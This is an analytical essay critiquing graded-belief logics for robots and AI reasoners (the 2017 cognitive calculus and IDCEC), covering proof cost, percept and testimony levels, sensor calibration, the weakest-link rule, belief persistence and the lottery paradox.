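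Without a threshold, the distance clause compares belief with withholding whenever Γ does not already prove that the agent believes φ. Wφ, written out as ¬Bφ ∧ ¬B¬φ, contains both Bφ and B¬φ, so it is always longer than either. No schema for belief in the 2017 calculus lets an agent infer that it lacks a belief, so the agent would have to add Wφ or something equivalent. If π counts added symbols and Γ contains nothing about φ, then believing φ is more reasonable than withholding it, and so is believing ¬φ. A robot with no information about a doorway would then, absurdly, find it beyond reasonable doubt both that somebody is there and that nobody is. In the murder example, s would reach level 3 before learning anything about what happened to the gun.

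A simple repair is to reserve level 3 for beliefs that Γ already proves, and to use distances only for level 2. This fits the murder example, where Alice's guilt reaches level 3 exactly when it becomes provable. But it would leave nearly all beliefs based on probabilistic evidence at level 2, however strong the evidence.

### Propositions that the agent knows to be false

Explanations often involve events that did not happen. For example, a robot may have to justify braking by saying what would have happened if it hadn't. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider an agent whose axioms Γ disprove two statements about the past, f and g. Both statements have probability 0, so probability cannot rank them. They use distance instead, and count believing f as more reasonable than believing g if proving f takes a smaller change to Γ. If a robot took the left corridor, believing "I took the right corridor"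 should be more reasonable than believing "I flew out of the window".

This application conflicts with the lottery example, which needs the bridge. The statements f and g both have probability 0, so with the bridge in place the probability clause applies and produces a tie. The program can use the distance clause only without the bridge, when it compares Bf and Bg directly as formulas that have no probabilities. One way to handle both examples is to treat a probability of 0 as if it were missing.

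The result is also more limited than the "uncertainty values" for counterfactuals promised in the paper. The agent can rank one falsehood above another, but f has no presumption in its favor because the agent already believes ¬f. The method also does not evaluate a conditional such as "if I had not braked, the cart would have hit her", which links two statements.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, define counterfactuals without grades. "If φ were true, ψ would be true" follows from a set of statements Γ if some subset of Γ is consistent with φ and proves ψ once φ is added. It also follows if φ contradicts itself. In one example, Γ contains "all humans are mortal" and "Socrates is human", so if Socrates were not mortal, he would not be human. This follows because the agent can keep the general law and drop the statement about Socrates.

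But the agent can also keep "Socrates is human" and drop the law. The same definition then implies that if Socrates were not mortal, he would still be human. The definition accepts any suitable subset, so both conditionals follow. The distance clause could help if π penalized giving up a general law more than giving up a fact about one man. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord mention joining the two systems as future work.

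### Rankings that go in a circle

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require "more reasonable than" to be transitive and asymmetric, but their clauses do not guarantee this. Suppose φ is "the elevator will be busy at noon", ψ is "the lobby will be crowded at noon" and χ is "Jack believes that the elevator will be busy at noon". Γ proves none of them, and their values are as follows.

| Proposition | Probability | Distance from Γ |
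|---|---|---|
| φ | 0.9 | 5 |
| ψ | 0.6 | 3 |
| χ | none | 4 |

φ is more reasonable than ψ, because 0.9 is greater than 0.6. Since χ has no probability, the other two comparisons use distance. ψ is more reasonable than χ, because 3 is less than 4, and χ is more reasonable than φ, because 4 is less than 5. Each proposition therefore loses to another, and an agent that wants to rely on the most reasonable of the three has no answer. The numbers are not far-fetched. Past records may show that the elevator is usually busy at noon, even though deriving this from the robot's axioms would take many extra assumptions.

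The circle arises because the probability clause is mixed with the other two. If Γ is consistent and every change to it has a positive cost, proof cost and distance together produce a single order, which cannot contain a circle. The provable propositions come first, from lowest to highest proof cost, and the rest follow, from nearest to most distant.

A designer could require proof costs and distances to agree with the probabilities wherever both exist. This would remove the circles, but the probability clause would then never change a ranking. Alternatively, the program could use probabilities only when every proposition being compared has one. Adding χ would then reverse the order of φ and ψ, because the program would have to switch to distances.

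### Is a short proof evidence of truth?

If the axioms in Γ are true, everything provable from them is true, however long the proof. So it is not obvious that proof length bears on Chisholm's two aims of believing truths and avoiding falsehoods.

The best argument for the proof-cost clause is that the axioms may be false, and a proof that uses more of them has more chances of including a false one. If ten independent premises each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that all are true is about 0.90. With fifty such premises, it is about 0.6. But this argument supports counting doubtful premises rather than lines of proof. A short proof from one premise with probability 0.7 is less reliable than a long proof from ten premises with probability 0.99. None of the paper's suggested cost functions accounts for how reliable the premises are.

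Counting lines can make a conjunction more reasonable than its parts. Suppose Γ contains the single axiom "the door is open and the light is on". The conjunction has a one-line proof, while "the door is open" needs a second line. Let X be another proposition whose shortest proof has two lines. The conjunction is then more reasonable than X, but "the door is open" is not. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's proof that higher levels include lower ones uses the condition that if a conjunction is more reasonable than X, so is each of its parts. This example violates that condition. They state that the condition follows from their definition of reasonableness, but with this cost function it does not.

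Many people make the corresponding mistake with probabilities. In the Linda problem, they judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Bringsjord and colleagues cite this problem as evidence that people rarely use probabilities correctly.

Proof length also depends on how an agent stores its beliefs. If a robot adds a theorem it has proved to its axioms, the theorem's proof shrinks to one line. Proof length depends on the logic too. Bringsjord and colleagues cite Gödel's speedup theorem, under which moving from first-order to second-order logic shortens some proofs by more than any computable function can bound. They see this as an advantage for automated reasoning. But if an agent ranks its beliefs by proof length, switching to a more powerful logic could change the ranking without any new evidence.

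Proof cost also doesn't help when the delivery robot's camera and laser scanner disagree about a doorway. Each percept leads to a belief in one step, so the two proofs have the same cost when measured by number of lines. Knowing how often each sensor is wrong would be much more useful.

### Finding the smallest change

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord count the choice of Pr, ρ, π and δ as an easy open problem of their system. Candidates for π are easy to write down, but finding a good one is probably among the harder problems, because in the murder example the choice of π determines whether there is any presumption against Alice.

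A sensible π would also have a larger value for giving up a strong belief than for giving up a weak one. Theories of belief revision, which deal with how to restore consistency when beliefs conflict, often rank beliefs by how reluctantly an agent should abandon them. Using such a ranking in the 2017 system would be circular, because the distances are supposed to determine how strong a belief is.

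One hard problem the paper lists is finding a tractable way to compute the minimum in the definition of δ. The program has to consider every set of formulas it might add or remove, and there are infinitely many sets to add. For each candidate, it has to check whether the changed axioms prove φ and whether they are consistent, and no algorithm can do either in general. Even choosing the right clause is difficult, since the distance clause applies only if Γ fails to prove at least one of the propositions. A prover that reaches its time limit has not shown that no proof exists, so with a short limit, a proposition with a long proof may be ranked as if it had none.

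The group's work on counterfactual conditionals gives some idea of how much computation the search takes, although the search in that work is simpler because it only removes formulas. In the worst case, the program has to try every subset of Γ, and 15 premises have 32,768 subsets. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe two shortcuts. If a subset proves the conclusion, so does every larger subset that contains it, and if a subset is consistent, so is every smaller subset within it. To test for consistency, their program looks for a contradiction until it reaches a time limit, and treats the set as consistent if it finds none.

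They tried the program on 16 small problems with 2 to 15 premises each. Proving a correct counterfactual took 2.5 seconds on average and 11.1 seconds at most, while proving an ordinary "if-then" statement from the same premises took 0.17 seconds on average. Counterfactuals with an absurd conclusion, which do not follow, took 19.7 seconds on average and about two minutes at most, mostly because of timeouts. They do not expect such cases to be common in practice, but such cases would be routine when computing δ, because a program can only show that a change is the smallest by ruling out all the smaller ones.

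A level can require many such computations. Level 2 requires two distances, one for Bφ and one for B¬φ. For level 5, the program has to establish that none of the infinitely many other beliefs is more reasonable. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord have an exact inference algorithm, but they expect an approximate one that selectively discards beliefs from a large knowledge base to be more useful.

The group's later rules avoid this search. In 2021, Bringsjord and colleagues compared numbers of agents instead. The IDCEC schemata in the 2024 paper set a belief's initial level based on whether the agent perceived the proposition or heard it from someone else.

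## Turning perception and testimony into graded beliefs

In IDCEC, a belief starts at level 4 if the agent perceived the proposition and at level 1 if another agent stated it. Neither starting level depends on how clear the percept was or how trustworthy the speaker is.

### From signal to formula

Much of the information in a camera image is lost when software turns the image into a formula such as P(r, t1, person). A typical detector is a neural network that outputs a label, a location and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the software keeps only detections that score above 0.5, it produces the same percept for a person detected with a score of 0.51 as for one detected with a score of 0.99, and no percept for one detected with a score of 0.49.

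In 2024, Bringsjord and colleagues connected their reasoner to ARCADIA, a program that models human perception and attention. ARCADIA's components produce data items, which may represent objects in view. In each cycle, ARCADIA selects one item as the focus of attention, giving priority to those relevant to the task, such as objects that have changed. When a fully represented object becomes the focus, ARCADIA sends a message about it to the adjudicator, which adds the percept to its knowledge base. The message only identifies the object, for example as a wall. The adjudicator uses its background knowledge to determine whether the object is a threat.

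An object that ARCADIA has only partly represented produces no message. In the group's simulated inspection of a suspicious building, dust rose before a drone could fully represent a device inside, so the drone's attention went to the dust cloud. The simulation uses a grid where people, the device and the dust are special tiles, which are far easier to recognize than a person in a camera image.

### From "certain" to "evident"

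The rules for percepts and statements have changed as follows.

| System | Scale | Level from a percept | Level from another agent's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 to 5 | 5 (certain) | No rule |
| IDCEC, 2021 | −6 to 6 | 4 | No rule |
| IDCEC, 2024 | −5 to 5 | 4 (evident) | 1 (more likely than not) |

Under the 2017 rule, a delivery robot whose camera and laser scanner give conflicting readings of a doorway is certain both that somebody is there and that nobody is. Because these two beliefs are at the same level, the ban on combining beliefs more than two levels apart does not stop the robot from combining them and becoming certain of any statement at all.

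The rule also departs from Chisholm's view, on which the robot could be certain that there appears to be a person in the doorway, but not that a person is really there.

Bringsjord and colleagues lowered the level for percepts to 4 in their 2021 version of IDCEC, whose scale went up to 6. If the names on the 2022 scale also fit the 2021 one, level 4 meant "overwhelmingly likely" in 2021, and percepts later moved up a grade to "evident" while staying at level 4.

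According to the 2024 paper, percepts do not reach level 5, certainty, because what an agent perceives in the external world may be an illusion. The group reserves certainty for mathematical propositions. Level 4 is still a high grade for a single camera reading, since it is above level 3, "beyond reasonable doubt".

The new rule also leaves in place the assumption that perception is infallible, because IDCEC keeps the DCEC schemata that lead from perception to knowledge and from knowledge to truth. The prover can therefore derive from P(r, t1, person) both that the robot believes at level 4 that a person is there and that a person is in fact there.

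If the scanner disagrees, the prover can derive both "person" and "¬person" as facts. The weakest-link rule's safeguard against inconsistent premises covers only the beliefs that the rule combines, so it does not stop the prover from deriving any statement from contradictory facts. The simplest repair is to drop the step from perception to knowledge, as the 2017 calculus did.

### What other agents say

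The 2017 calculus has no operator for communication. In DCEC, S(s, h, t, φ) means that agent s tells agent h at time t that φ. One schema lets the prover infer that h then believes that s believes φ. This assumes that speakers are sincere, but not that they are correct. Under the 2024 rule, h also believes φ itself at level 1 at any later time. This is consistent with the 2021 adjudicator, where one believer is enough for level 1.

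Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate the percept and testimony rules with the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that does not hide it and offers the contestant a chance to switch. Switching wins two times out of three, but most people think the contestant should stay. They assign level 4 to the belief that the contestant should switch, because the argument for it depends on what the agent perceives of the game. The belief that the contestant should stay gets at most level 1, because its main support is that many people say so. The adjudicator therefore accepts the argument for switching.

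This is the right answer, but the two rules do not produce it from the puzzle as stated in the paper. The host *tells* the contestant that one of the doors hides a million dollars and that he knows what is behind each door. The argument for switching depends on both premises. Because they are testimony, the contestant believes them at level 1, so "switch" also gets level 1 by the weakest-link rule, and the two conclusions tie. To get level 4, a designer has to supply the rules of the game another way, such as by adding them to the background axioms at a higher level.

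### What a fixed level leaves out

How strongly a percept should support a belief depends on the viewing conditions. Suppose a robot works in a building where half of all doorways have a person in them. In clear air, its detector reports a person in 95 percent of occupied doorways and 1 percent of empty ones, so about 99 percent of its reports of a person are correct. In fog, it reports a person in 60 percent of occupied doorways and 30 percent of empty ones, so only about 67 percent of those reports are correct. IDCEC assigns level 4 to the reports in both conditions.

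How often doorways are occupied also matters. If only 1 percent are occupied at night, a report in clear air is correct only about 49 percent of the time, because there are so many empty doorways that they produce slightly more than half of the reports. "Counterbalanced" would describe this evidence better than "evident", even though the camera works as well as before.

The testimony rule has the same problem. A witness who is right 99 percent of the time and one who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin both produce beliefs at level 1. The coin tosser's answer should not change the level at all. The rule also ignores how the speaker knows. A theorem from a mathematician and a rumor that has passed through ten people both get level 1.

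As a result, reports from the robot's own foggy camera, only 67 percent of which are correct, get a higher level than statements from a witness who is almost never wrong. The level can even depend on how engineers divide up the software. A laser scanner's readings are percepts at level 4 if the robot carries the scanner, but statements at level 1 if a second robot carries it and sends the same readings by radio.

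A designer can add background axioms that treat particular sensors or speakers differently. Bringsjord and colleagues do this in the building study by setting a weight for each sensor by hand. A robot's manufacturer usually knows a good deal about its sensors, so the fixed levels are best seen as defaults for an agent that knows nothing about its sources.

### PERI.2 in the fog

The group used a physical robot, PERI.2, to test what happens when percepts are missing. PERI.2 has two mechanical hands and three industrial cameras. The study uses Meta-Forms, a commercial puzzle game with picture clues. Its nine pieces are a triangle, a square and a circle, each in red, blue and yellow.

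Software translates each clue into a formula. One clue, for example, shows that the blue square belongs at position 1, 2, 4 or 5. PERI.2 also knows that other pieces already occupy three of these positions. The prover eliminates those three one at a time and concludes that the blue square belongs at position 4. PERI.2 then knows where the piece goes, forms the intention to put it there and does so.

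When fog covered three of the clues, the prover lacked the formulas for some key clues and could no longer eliminate enough of the alternatives. PERI.2 did not guess, because it must have a proof for every action. This is useful in a machine that might otherwise act on whatever seems most plausible.

However, the fog only removed clues and did not make the cameras misread any. If fog had made a blue square look like a blue circle, the prover could have found a valid proof that put the wrong piece at position 4. Refusing to act without a proof does not prevent this kind of error. Bringsjord and colleagues report one solved puzzle and one failure in fog, but not how often the robot misreads clues or how dense the fog must be before the robot stops finding proofs.

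The study also makes little use of graded belief. The printed formula for the clue has no level, and the proof leads to knowledge. If PERI.2 could see enough of a half-visible clue to think position 4 more likely than position 5, it could believe this at level 1 and place the piece provisionally, since mistakes in a puzzle are easy to undo. For a task in which mistakes are dangerous, it could require level 3 or wait for the fog to clear. IDCEC has levels 1 and 3, but its percept rule cannot produce them, because a perceived proposition always starts at level 4.

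### Levels in the driving cases

Driving is a harder test because a car often has to act before it has a clear view. In their paper on the 2018 Uber crash, Giancola and colleagues propose a car with several reasoners, which may take input from neural networks or symbolic reasoning, and an adjudicator that chooses between them. They compare two reasoners. The first, r1, discards the pedestrian's past positions whenever her label changes, as the Uber software did. The second, r2, keeps them regardless of the label.

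When the radar first detects the pedestrian, both reasoners believe at level 1 that she is stationary and that the car will not hit her. When the lidar (a laser scanner) detects her less than half a second later, r1 still believes this and concludes at level 1 that the car need not brake. By then r2 believes at level 2 that she is moving and that she does not perceive the car. It concludes at level 2 that the car will hit her and therefore has to brake. The adjudicator follows r2 because its conclusion has the higher level.

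ShadowProver generated simplified versions of the two arguments in 0.35 and 0.32 seconds. Giancola and colleagues calculate that the car could have started braking 0.35 seconds after the first lidar detection, about 4.85 seconds before the collision. They had not yet implemented everything the full arguments would need.

Giancola and colleagues assign the levels by hand rather than taking them from a network's confidence scores. They justify this by saying that r2's belief rests on multiple observations, while r1's beliefs each rest on a single one. If both reasoners had received their readings as percepts under the 2024 rule, both would have started from level 4, and the difference in level that decides the case would have been lost unless other premises restored it.

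Counting observations is reasonable if their errors are independent. Two readings that each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong are then both wrong only 1 percent of the time. But a detector that mistakes a coat for a person in one video frame will probably do so in the next thirty as well. And a person walking at 1.4 meters per second moves only 0.7 meters in half a second. Whether r2 should believe at level 2 that the pedestrian is moving therefore depends on how precisely the radar and the lidar measure her position, not just on the number of readings.

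Many judgments in traffic also go well beyond what a driver perceives. Giancola and colleagues describe a driver who wants to merge onto a crowded highway and makes eye contact with the driver behind a gap. The second driver flashes their high beams. The flash has no official meaning, but the first driver interprets it as showing that the second has seen them, understands that they want to merge and intends to let them in. In IDCEC, the percept rule would assign level 4 to the belief that the lights flashed. The interpretation needs a further premise about what drivers mean by flashing their lights, and neither of the two rules supplies a level for that premise.

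Giancola's intersection example, in which a car accelerates toward a red light, has the same structure. The waiting driver perceives the acceleration, but the conclusion that the car will run the light also depends on a generalization about how drivers behave. Giancola calls this conclusion "highly likely", which is around level 2 or 3 on the 2024 scale. If the generalization has level 2, the conclusion gets level 2 whether the percept is at 3, 4 or 5. An inflated percept level matters most when the percept is the weakest part of the argument, as it would be on a dark road in heavy rain.

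### From confidence scores to levels

A learned detector's confidence scores could supply levels of belief, but they may not match its accuracy. A detector is calibrated if, for example, it is right 90 percent of the time when its score is 0.9. Neural networks are often overconfident, particularly on images unlike those in their training data.

A robot with a single detector does not strictly need calibration. Levels only indicate rank, so it is enough that reports with higher scores are correct more often. But if the robot compares sources, a level 2 belief from a camera should be about as reliable as a level 2 belief from a scanner or a witness. Suppose the camera's reports with a score of 0.9 are correct 70 percent of the time, while the scanner's reports with a score of 0.8 are correct 90 percent of the time. If the levels follow the raw scores, the robot will trust the less reliable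 sensor.

A sound conversion could work as follows.

1. The designer collects test images from the places, times of day and weather in which the robot will operate, along with the correct answers.
2. For each range of scores, the designer measures how often the detector's reports are correct, with separate figures for conditions such as fog.
3. The designer chooses a minimum accuracy for each level, such as 80 percent for level 2 and 99 percent for level 3, and uses the same minimums for every sensor.
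4. The robot monitors its conditions and lowers the level when they differ from those in the tests.

The designer chooses the percentages, since IDCEC does not link levels to probabilities. Using measured accuracy to assign the first level does not commit the rest of the calculus to probability theory. The designer can also set stricter minimums where a false belief could lead to injury.

The existing percept rule is enough for this if the software passes on the formula for "the detector has reported a person, with a score above 0.9, in fog" instead of the formula for "a person is in the doorway". The robot believes the new formula, "report", at level 4, and its background axioms include a belief at level 2 that if "report" is true, a person is there. By the weakest-link rule, it believes at level 2 that a person is there. An engineer can then inspect the detector's reliability as a premise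 in the proof. DCEC's assumption that percepts are true also does less harm, because the detector did make the report, even if the object in the doorway was a coat.

The level of that conditional should reflect how often the detector's reports are correct, not how often the conditional is true. In classical logic, "if report, then person" is false only when there is a report and no person. If the detector makes such reports in one image out of 1,000 and half of them are wrong, the conditional is true for 99.95 percent of images, mostly because there is no report. It therefore seems to deserve a high level, even though any given report is as likely to be wrong as right.

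Missed objects need separate treatment because a person the detector overlooks has no score to convert. The 2024 building study assigns level 0 in such cases, but whether that is appropriate depends on the detector. In the building where half the doorways are occupied, when the detector reports nobody in a doorway, the chance that somebody is there is 5 percent in clear air and 36 percent in fog. A robot that has to avoid hitting people should treat these two doorways very differently.

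### Is perception somebody else's job?

In the 2021 paper, Bringsjord and colleagues imagine a critic who objects that their calculi apply only after perception has happened, which leaves out one of the hardest parts of the problem. The critic calls this the Achilles heel of their work on machine ethics. They reply that this is a division of labor, in which the reasoning properly begins once other software has turned the sensor data into formulas. They admit that they "took liberties" in assuming adequate perception for their scenario, say that perception research is outside their expertise, and hope that others will combine perception with this kind of reasoning.

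This division of work is reasonable, since nobody expects a theorem prover to recognize pedestrians, and a modular design lets engineers replace a detector without rewriting the ethics. But the reply leaves open what the perception software should pass to the prover. If it passes only P(r, t1, person), the prover can't infer that there was fog or that the score was low, however good its reasoning is. Better detectors would make errors rarer, but the prover still couldn't identify which percepts were doubtful.

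By 2024, the group was treating the missing connection between perception and reasoning as a problem it had to solve itself. Bringsjord and colleagues write that the lead author, after three decades in logic-based AI, knows of only a handful of systems that genuinely integrate the two. Their work with ARCADIA and PERI.2 responds by giving the reasoner a model of attention and real cameras, but the percepts that reach the prover still include no information about their quality.

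## Carrying strength through a proof

An agent that gets graded beliefs from its sensors and from other agents also needs levels for the conclusions it draws from those beliefs. The 2017 system and IDCEC both assign these levels with the weakest-link rule.

### Two versions of the rule

If an agent believes φ₁, …, φₘ at levels σ₁, …, σₘ, and these formulas together prove φ, then under the rule the agent believes φ at the lowest of these levels, min(σ₁, …, σₘ). The two systems add different conditions to this rule.

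| | 2017 system | IDCEC |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of the premises | The highest and lowest differ by at most 2 | Each is between 0 and 5 |
| Content of the premises | No condition | Together they do not prove a contradiction |
| Times | The agent may have formed the premises at different times, all earlier than the conclusion | The agent believes all the premises and the conclusion at the same time |

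The two-level limit is a default that a designer can change. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use it only to solve the lottery paradox, but it also affects ordinary reasoning. Suppose a robot is certain (level 5) that a car is accelerating toward a red light, and has some presumption (level 2) that cars that do this will not stop. The levels are three apart, so the robot cannot combine the two beliefs to draw any conclusion about this car unless it is allowed to treat its percept as less than certain first.

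IDCEC has no such limit. Giancola and colleagues illustrate this with the Nixon Diamond, a standard puzzle in AI. Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Richard Nixon was both. In their version, the agent believes at level 4 that Quakers are pacifists but only at level 1 that Nixon was a Quaker, since the main evidence is that his parents were. It therefore believes at level 1 that he was a pacifist. It also believes at level 5 that he was a Republican, because he registered as one, and at level 3 that Republicans are not pacifists, so it believes at level 3 that he was not a pacifist. The four premises are contradictory together, but each argument uses only two of them, and those two are consistent. The 2017 limit would have blocked the Quaker argument, because levels 4 and 1 are too far apart.

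### Pollock's weakest link

Giancola and colleagues say their rule essentially formalizes the weakest link principle. John Pollock (1940–2009), who wrote the OSCAR program, defended this principle as part of a theory of defeasible reasoning. According to *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, he developed one of the first formal systems for inference based on arguments.

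The theory is built on defeasible reasons, which support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the example of a wall that looks gray. Its appearance is a reason to believe that it is gray, but it could be white and in dim light. In *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001), Pollock holds that an argument is exactly as strong as its weakest part, whether that is a poorly justified premise or a weak defeasible reason.

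He argues for this first for deductive arguments and then extends it to defeasible ones. Let P be a defeasible reason for Q. An agent can suppose P, infer Q, and conclude "if P, then Q". This conditional depends on no premises, so its degree of justification depends only on the strength of the reason. Any defeasible argument can thus be turned into a deductive one whose premises include uncertain conditionals. IDCEC arguments already have this form. The weakest-link rule permits only deductive steps, and the uncertainty of a rule of thumb is represented by the level of a conditional, such as "if the detector reports a person, a person is there".

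Pollock's argument for the deductive case is also his argument against treating degrees of justification as probabilities. If 100 independent premises each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that all are true is 0.37. If justification worked like probability, nobody could be justified in relying on all 100 at once. But an engineer building a bridge will readily compute the size of a girder from 100 independent measurements. Pollock concludes that deduction leads from justified beliefs to justified beliefs however many premises it uses, so the strength of the conclusion depends only on the weakest premise.

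The bridge example is less convincing than it looks because the engineer does not need every measurement to be right. Small errors partly cancel out, and engineers add a safety margin for the rest, so "This girder is strong enough" can be far more probable than "all 100 measurements are accurate".

One can also deny that deduction always preserves justification. A writer may have good grounds for each sentence in a long book and also for expecting a mistake somewhere in it (the preface paradox). If so, the writer should not believe the conjunction of all the sentences, even though it follows from them.

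Pollock's own theory lends some support to this reply. Under its rule of statistical syllogism, if something is an A and most As are Bs, there is a defeasible reason to believe that it is a B, and the reason is stronger the higher the probability that an A is a B. With 500 measurements instead of 100, the probability that at least one is wrong is 0.993. The rule therefore provides a stronger reason to believe that there is an error than the weakest link principle provides to believe that there is none, since the latter reason is only as strong as the 0.99 behind each measurement.

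Many systems of formal argumentation use a different principle, called last-link, which judges an argument only by the last defeasible rules it applies. *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (2025) lists weakest-link and last-link among the most popular options in ASPIC+, a general framework for such systems. For reasoning about norms, *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) reports that researchers usually consider last-link more reasonable. If an argument ends with an important norm, last-link ranks the argument highly even if the facts that trigger the norm are doubtful. IDCEC uses weakest-link for all beliefs, so a belief about a duty is never stronger than the weakest factual premise behind it. This is the better choice for a robot estimating how likely the duty is to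 apply, but the resulting level doesn't reflect how important the duty is.

### Beliefs that go stale

People constantly rely on beliefs they formed a moment ago. Pollock describes someone in a courtyard with two clock towers who wants to know whether the clocks agree. The observer cannot look at both at once, so they have to assume that the first clock still shows roughly the same time when they turn to the second.

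The 2017 rule allows no exceptions to this assumption. Every formula is provable from itself, so an agent that believes φ at level 3 at noon can derive a belief in φ at level 3 for every later moment, and no new information can end the belief.

In IDCEC, the weakest-link rule applies only within a single moment, and a separate persistence rule carries beliefs forward in time. Suppose agent a believes φ at level σ at time t₁. Then a still believes φ at level σ at a later time t₂ unless the background axioms Γ prove ¬B<sup>σ</sup>(a, t₂, φ).

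This rule is defeasible, because adding a formula to Γ can remove its conclusion. However, the belief ends only if Γ proves that agent a does not believe φ at level σ. Proving that φ is false is not enough, and neither is a new belief in ¬φ, because none of the printed schemata derive the absence of the old belief from either. No algorithm can always determine that a proof does not exist, so a prover with a time limit will sometimes keep a belief it should have dropped.

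How much harm this does depends on whether the formula includes a time. "A person is in the doorway at noon" stays true, so keeping the belief does no harm. "A person is in the doorway" can become false within seconds. Bringsjord and colleagues leave out the time in their puzzle study, where the formula for a shape's position mentions only the shape and the position. This is harmless in a puzzle whose solution never changes, but a robot that did the same with doorways could be left with false beliefs. If a person in a doorway has an even chance of staying each additional minute, the chance that they will stay for ten minutes is about one in a thousand, but the robot would still believe at level 4, "evident", that they are there.

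Pollock avoids this by making the reason to believe that something is still true weaker as time passes. If a state has probability ρ of lasting one unit of time, it has probability ρ<sup>n</sup> of lasting n units. In his example, an object looks red at first and blue later. Its earlier appearance is a reason to think that it is still red, but its current appearance is a stronger reason to think that it is blue. The agent therefore concludes that the object has changed color.

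An IDCEC agent in the same situation has two conflicting beliefs of equal strength. The old percept produced a level 4 belief that the object is red, which persists at that level. The new percept produces a level 4 belief that the object is not red. Without further axioms, nothing favors the more recent belief.

To fix this with the mirror rule, under which believing ¬φ at level σ is the same as believing φ at level −σ, a designer has to add two more rules. If each proposition can have only one level, a new belief in ¬φ at level 4 ends the agent's old belief in φ at level 4. But a rumor would have the same effect. If another agent says that the doorway is empty, the robot believes this at level 1, so it believes "a person is in the doorway" at level −1. Its old belief at level 4 then ends, although it saw the person a second ago. The designer therefore has to add that a new belief replaces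 an old one only if it is at least as strong, and that the level of an old belief falls over time, quickly for beliefs about people and slowly for beliefs about walls.

### The lottery paradox

The philosopher Henry Kyburg published the lottery paradox in 1961. In the version that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use, an agent knows everything about a fair lottery with a trillion tickets, exactly one of which will win, and therefore believes that some ticket will win. But the probability that ticket 1 will win is 10⁻¹². This is lower, they write, than the probability that a door falling off a passing Boeing 747 will crush someone who steps outside a minute from now. People rationally believe that this will not happen to them, so the agent may also believe that ticket 1 will lose. It may believe the same of every other ticket. By closure, the agent also believes that no ticket will win.

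Kyburg concluded that a rational agent can believe each of several propositions without believing their conjunction. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord keep conjunction and give beliefs levels of strength. Their agent believes at level 5 that some ticket will win, and believes of each ticket, at level 2, that it will lose. They conclude by the weakest-link rule that the agent believes at level 2 that no ticket will win. The two opposed beliefs are three levels apart, so the agent cannot combine them.

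From its beliefs about single tickets, the agent can derive at level 2 that tickets 1 to 10¹² will all lose. To conclude that no ticket will win, it also needs the premise that these are all the tickets. This premise is part of the description of the lottery, which the agent believes at level 5. The limit that stops the agent from combining its two opposed beliefs therefore also stops it from deriving one of them, that no ticket will win.

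The agent can complete the derivation if it may treat its certain beliefs as weaker ones. The 2017 paper allows this through a theorem that a belief held at any level is also held at every lower level. The agent then believes at level 2 that these are all the tickets, and so that no ticket will win. But it also believes at level 2 that some ticket will win. Because the two beliefs are at the same level, the agent can combine them, and every proposition follows at level 2. If the agent may not lower its beliefs, it avoids this contradiction but can't derive that no ticket will win, so the published solution does not work as written.

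Giving up the theorem would not be enough to preserve the limit, because the weakest-link rule can itself lower the strength of a belief. Suppose the agent also believes at level 4 that it will rain tomorrow.

1. It combines "some ticket will win" (level 5) with "it will rain" (level 4), and so believes the conjunction at level 4.
2. From this conjunction alone, it derives "some ticket will win" at level 4.
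3. Level 4 is only two above level 2, so it can now combine this with its beliefs that each ticket will lose, and derives a contradiction at level 2.

A designer could set the limit to 0, but then the agent could combine only beliefs at exactly the same level. It could not, for example, combine a percept that is certain with a generalization that is evident.

The paradox also arises with three tickets instead of a trillion, because level 2 requires only that losing be more probable than winning. Each ticket has a 2/3 probability of losing, and the agent has some presumption that all three will lose.

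### The lottery in IDCEC

The IDCEC schemata in the 2024 paper do not derive levels from probabilities, so suppose a designer assigns the levels for a lottery. Each belief that a particular ticket will lose gets level 3, "overwhelmingly likely", and each statement in the description of the lottery gets level 5. The beliefs about the tickets are consistent with each other and with the statement that these are all the tickets, so the agent can combine them and believe at level 3 that no ticket will win. It also believes at level 5 that some ticket will win. The consistency condition prevents it from using both beliefs as premises in the same step, so it cannot derive a contradiction.

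The condition is less effective against explosion, because it covers only the premises of a single step. From "no ticket will win", the agent can derive "no ticket will win, or the moon is made of cheese" at level 3. This belief is consistent with "some ticket will win", since both are true if a ticket wins and the moon is made of cheese. The agent may then combine them to conclude, at level 3, that the moon is made of cheese. The same two steps work for any pair of opposed beliefs, including conflicting reports from a camera and a laser scanner.

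To prevent this, the prover can record which starting beliefs each conclusion depends on, and combine conclusions only if their starting beliefs are jointly consistent. The conclusion about the moon depends on the beliefs that each ticket will lose and the belief that one will win. These beliefs are jointly inconsistent, so the prover would reject the conclusion.

Even with this repair, the agent still believes both "some ticket will win" and "no ticket will win", because each depends on a consistent set of beliefs. The agent could give up the weaker belief, but it would still hold the trillion beliefs about single tickets from which it derived that belief.

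The agent also gets a pair of opposed beliefs about every ticket. The beliefs that every ticket except ticket 1 will lose are consistent with the belief that some ticket will win. Together they prove that ticket 1 will win, and the lowest level among them is 3. So the agent considers it overwhelmingly likely that ticket 1 will win and overwhelmingly likely that it will lose, and the same is true of every other ticket. Since the levels are equal, the agent cannot resolve the conflict by choosing the stronger belief.

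Pollock uses this same structure to solve the paradox and remove all the contradictions. The argument that a ticket will lose has an equally strong counterargument that it will win, so both fail. Pollock calls this collective defeat. The agent should not believe that any particular ticket will lose, but may still believe that this is highly probable.

The solution may rule out too much, however. *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013) discusses the objection that one can "lotterize" almost any inductive inference. Suppose a company has 10,000 robots, and its records show that exactly one battery will fail today. No robot may then believe that its own battery will last, even though the probability is 0.9999. A robot could hold this belief if it knew only the probability and not that one battery in the fleet will fail, although this extra knowledge does not change the probability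 for any single robot.

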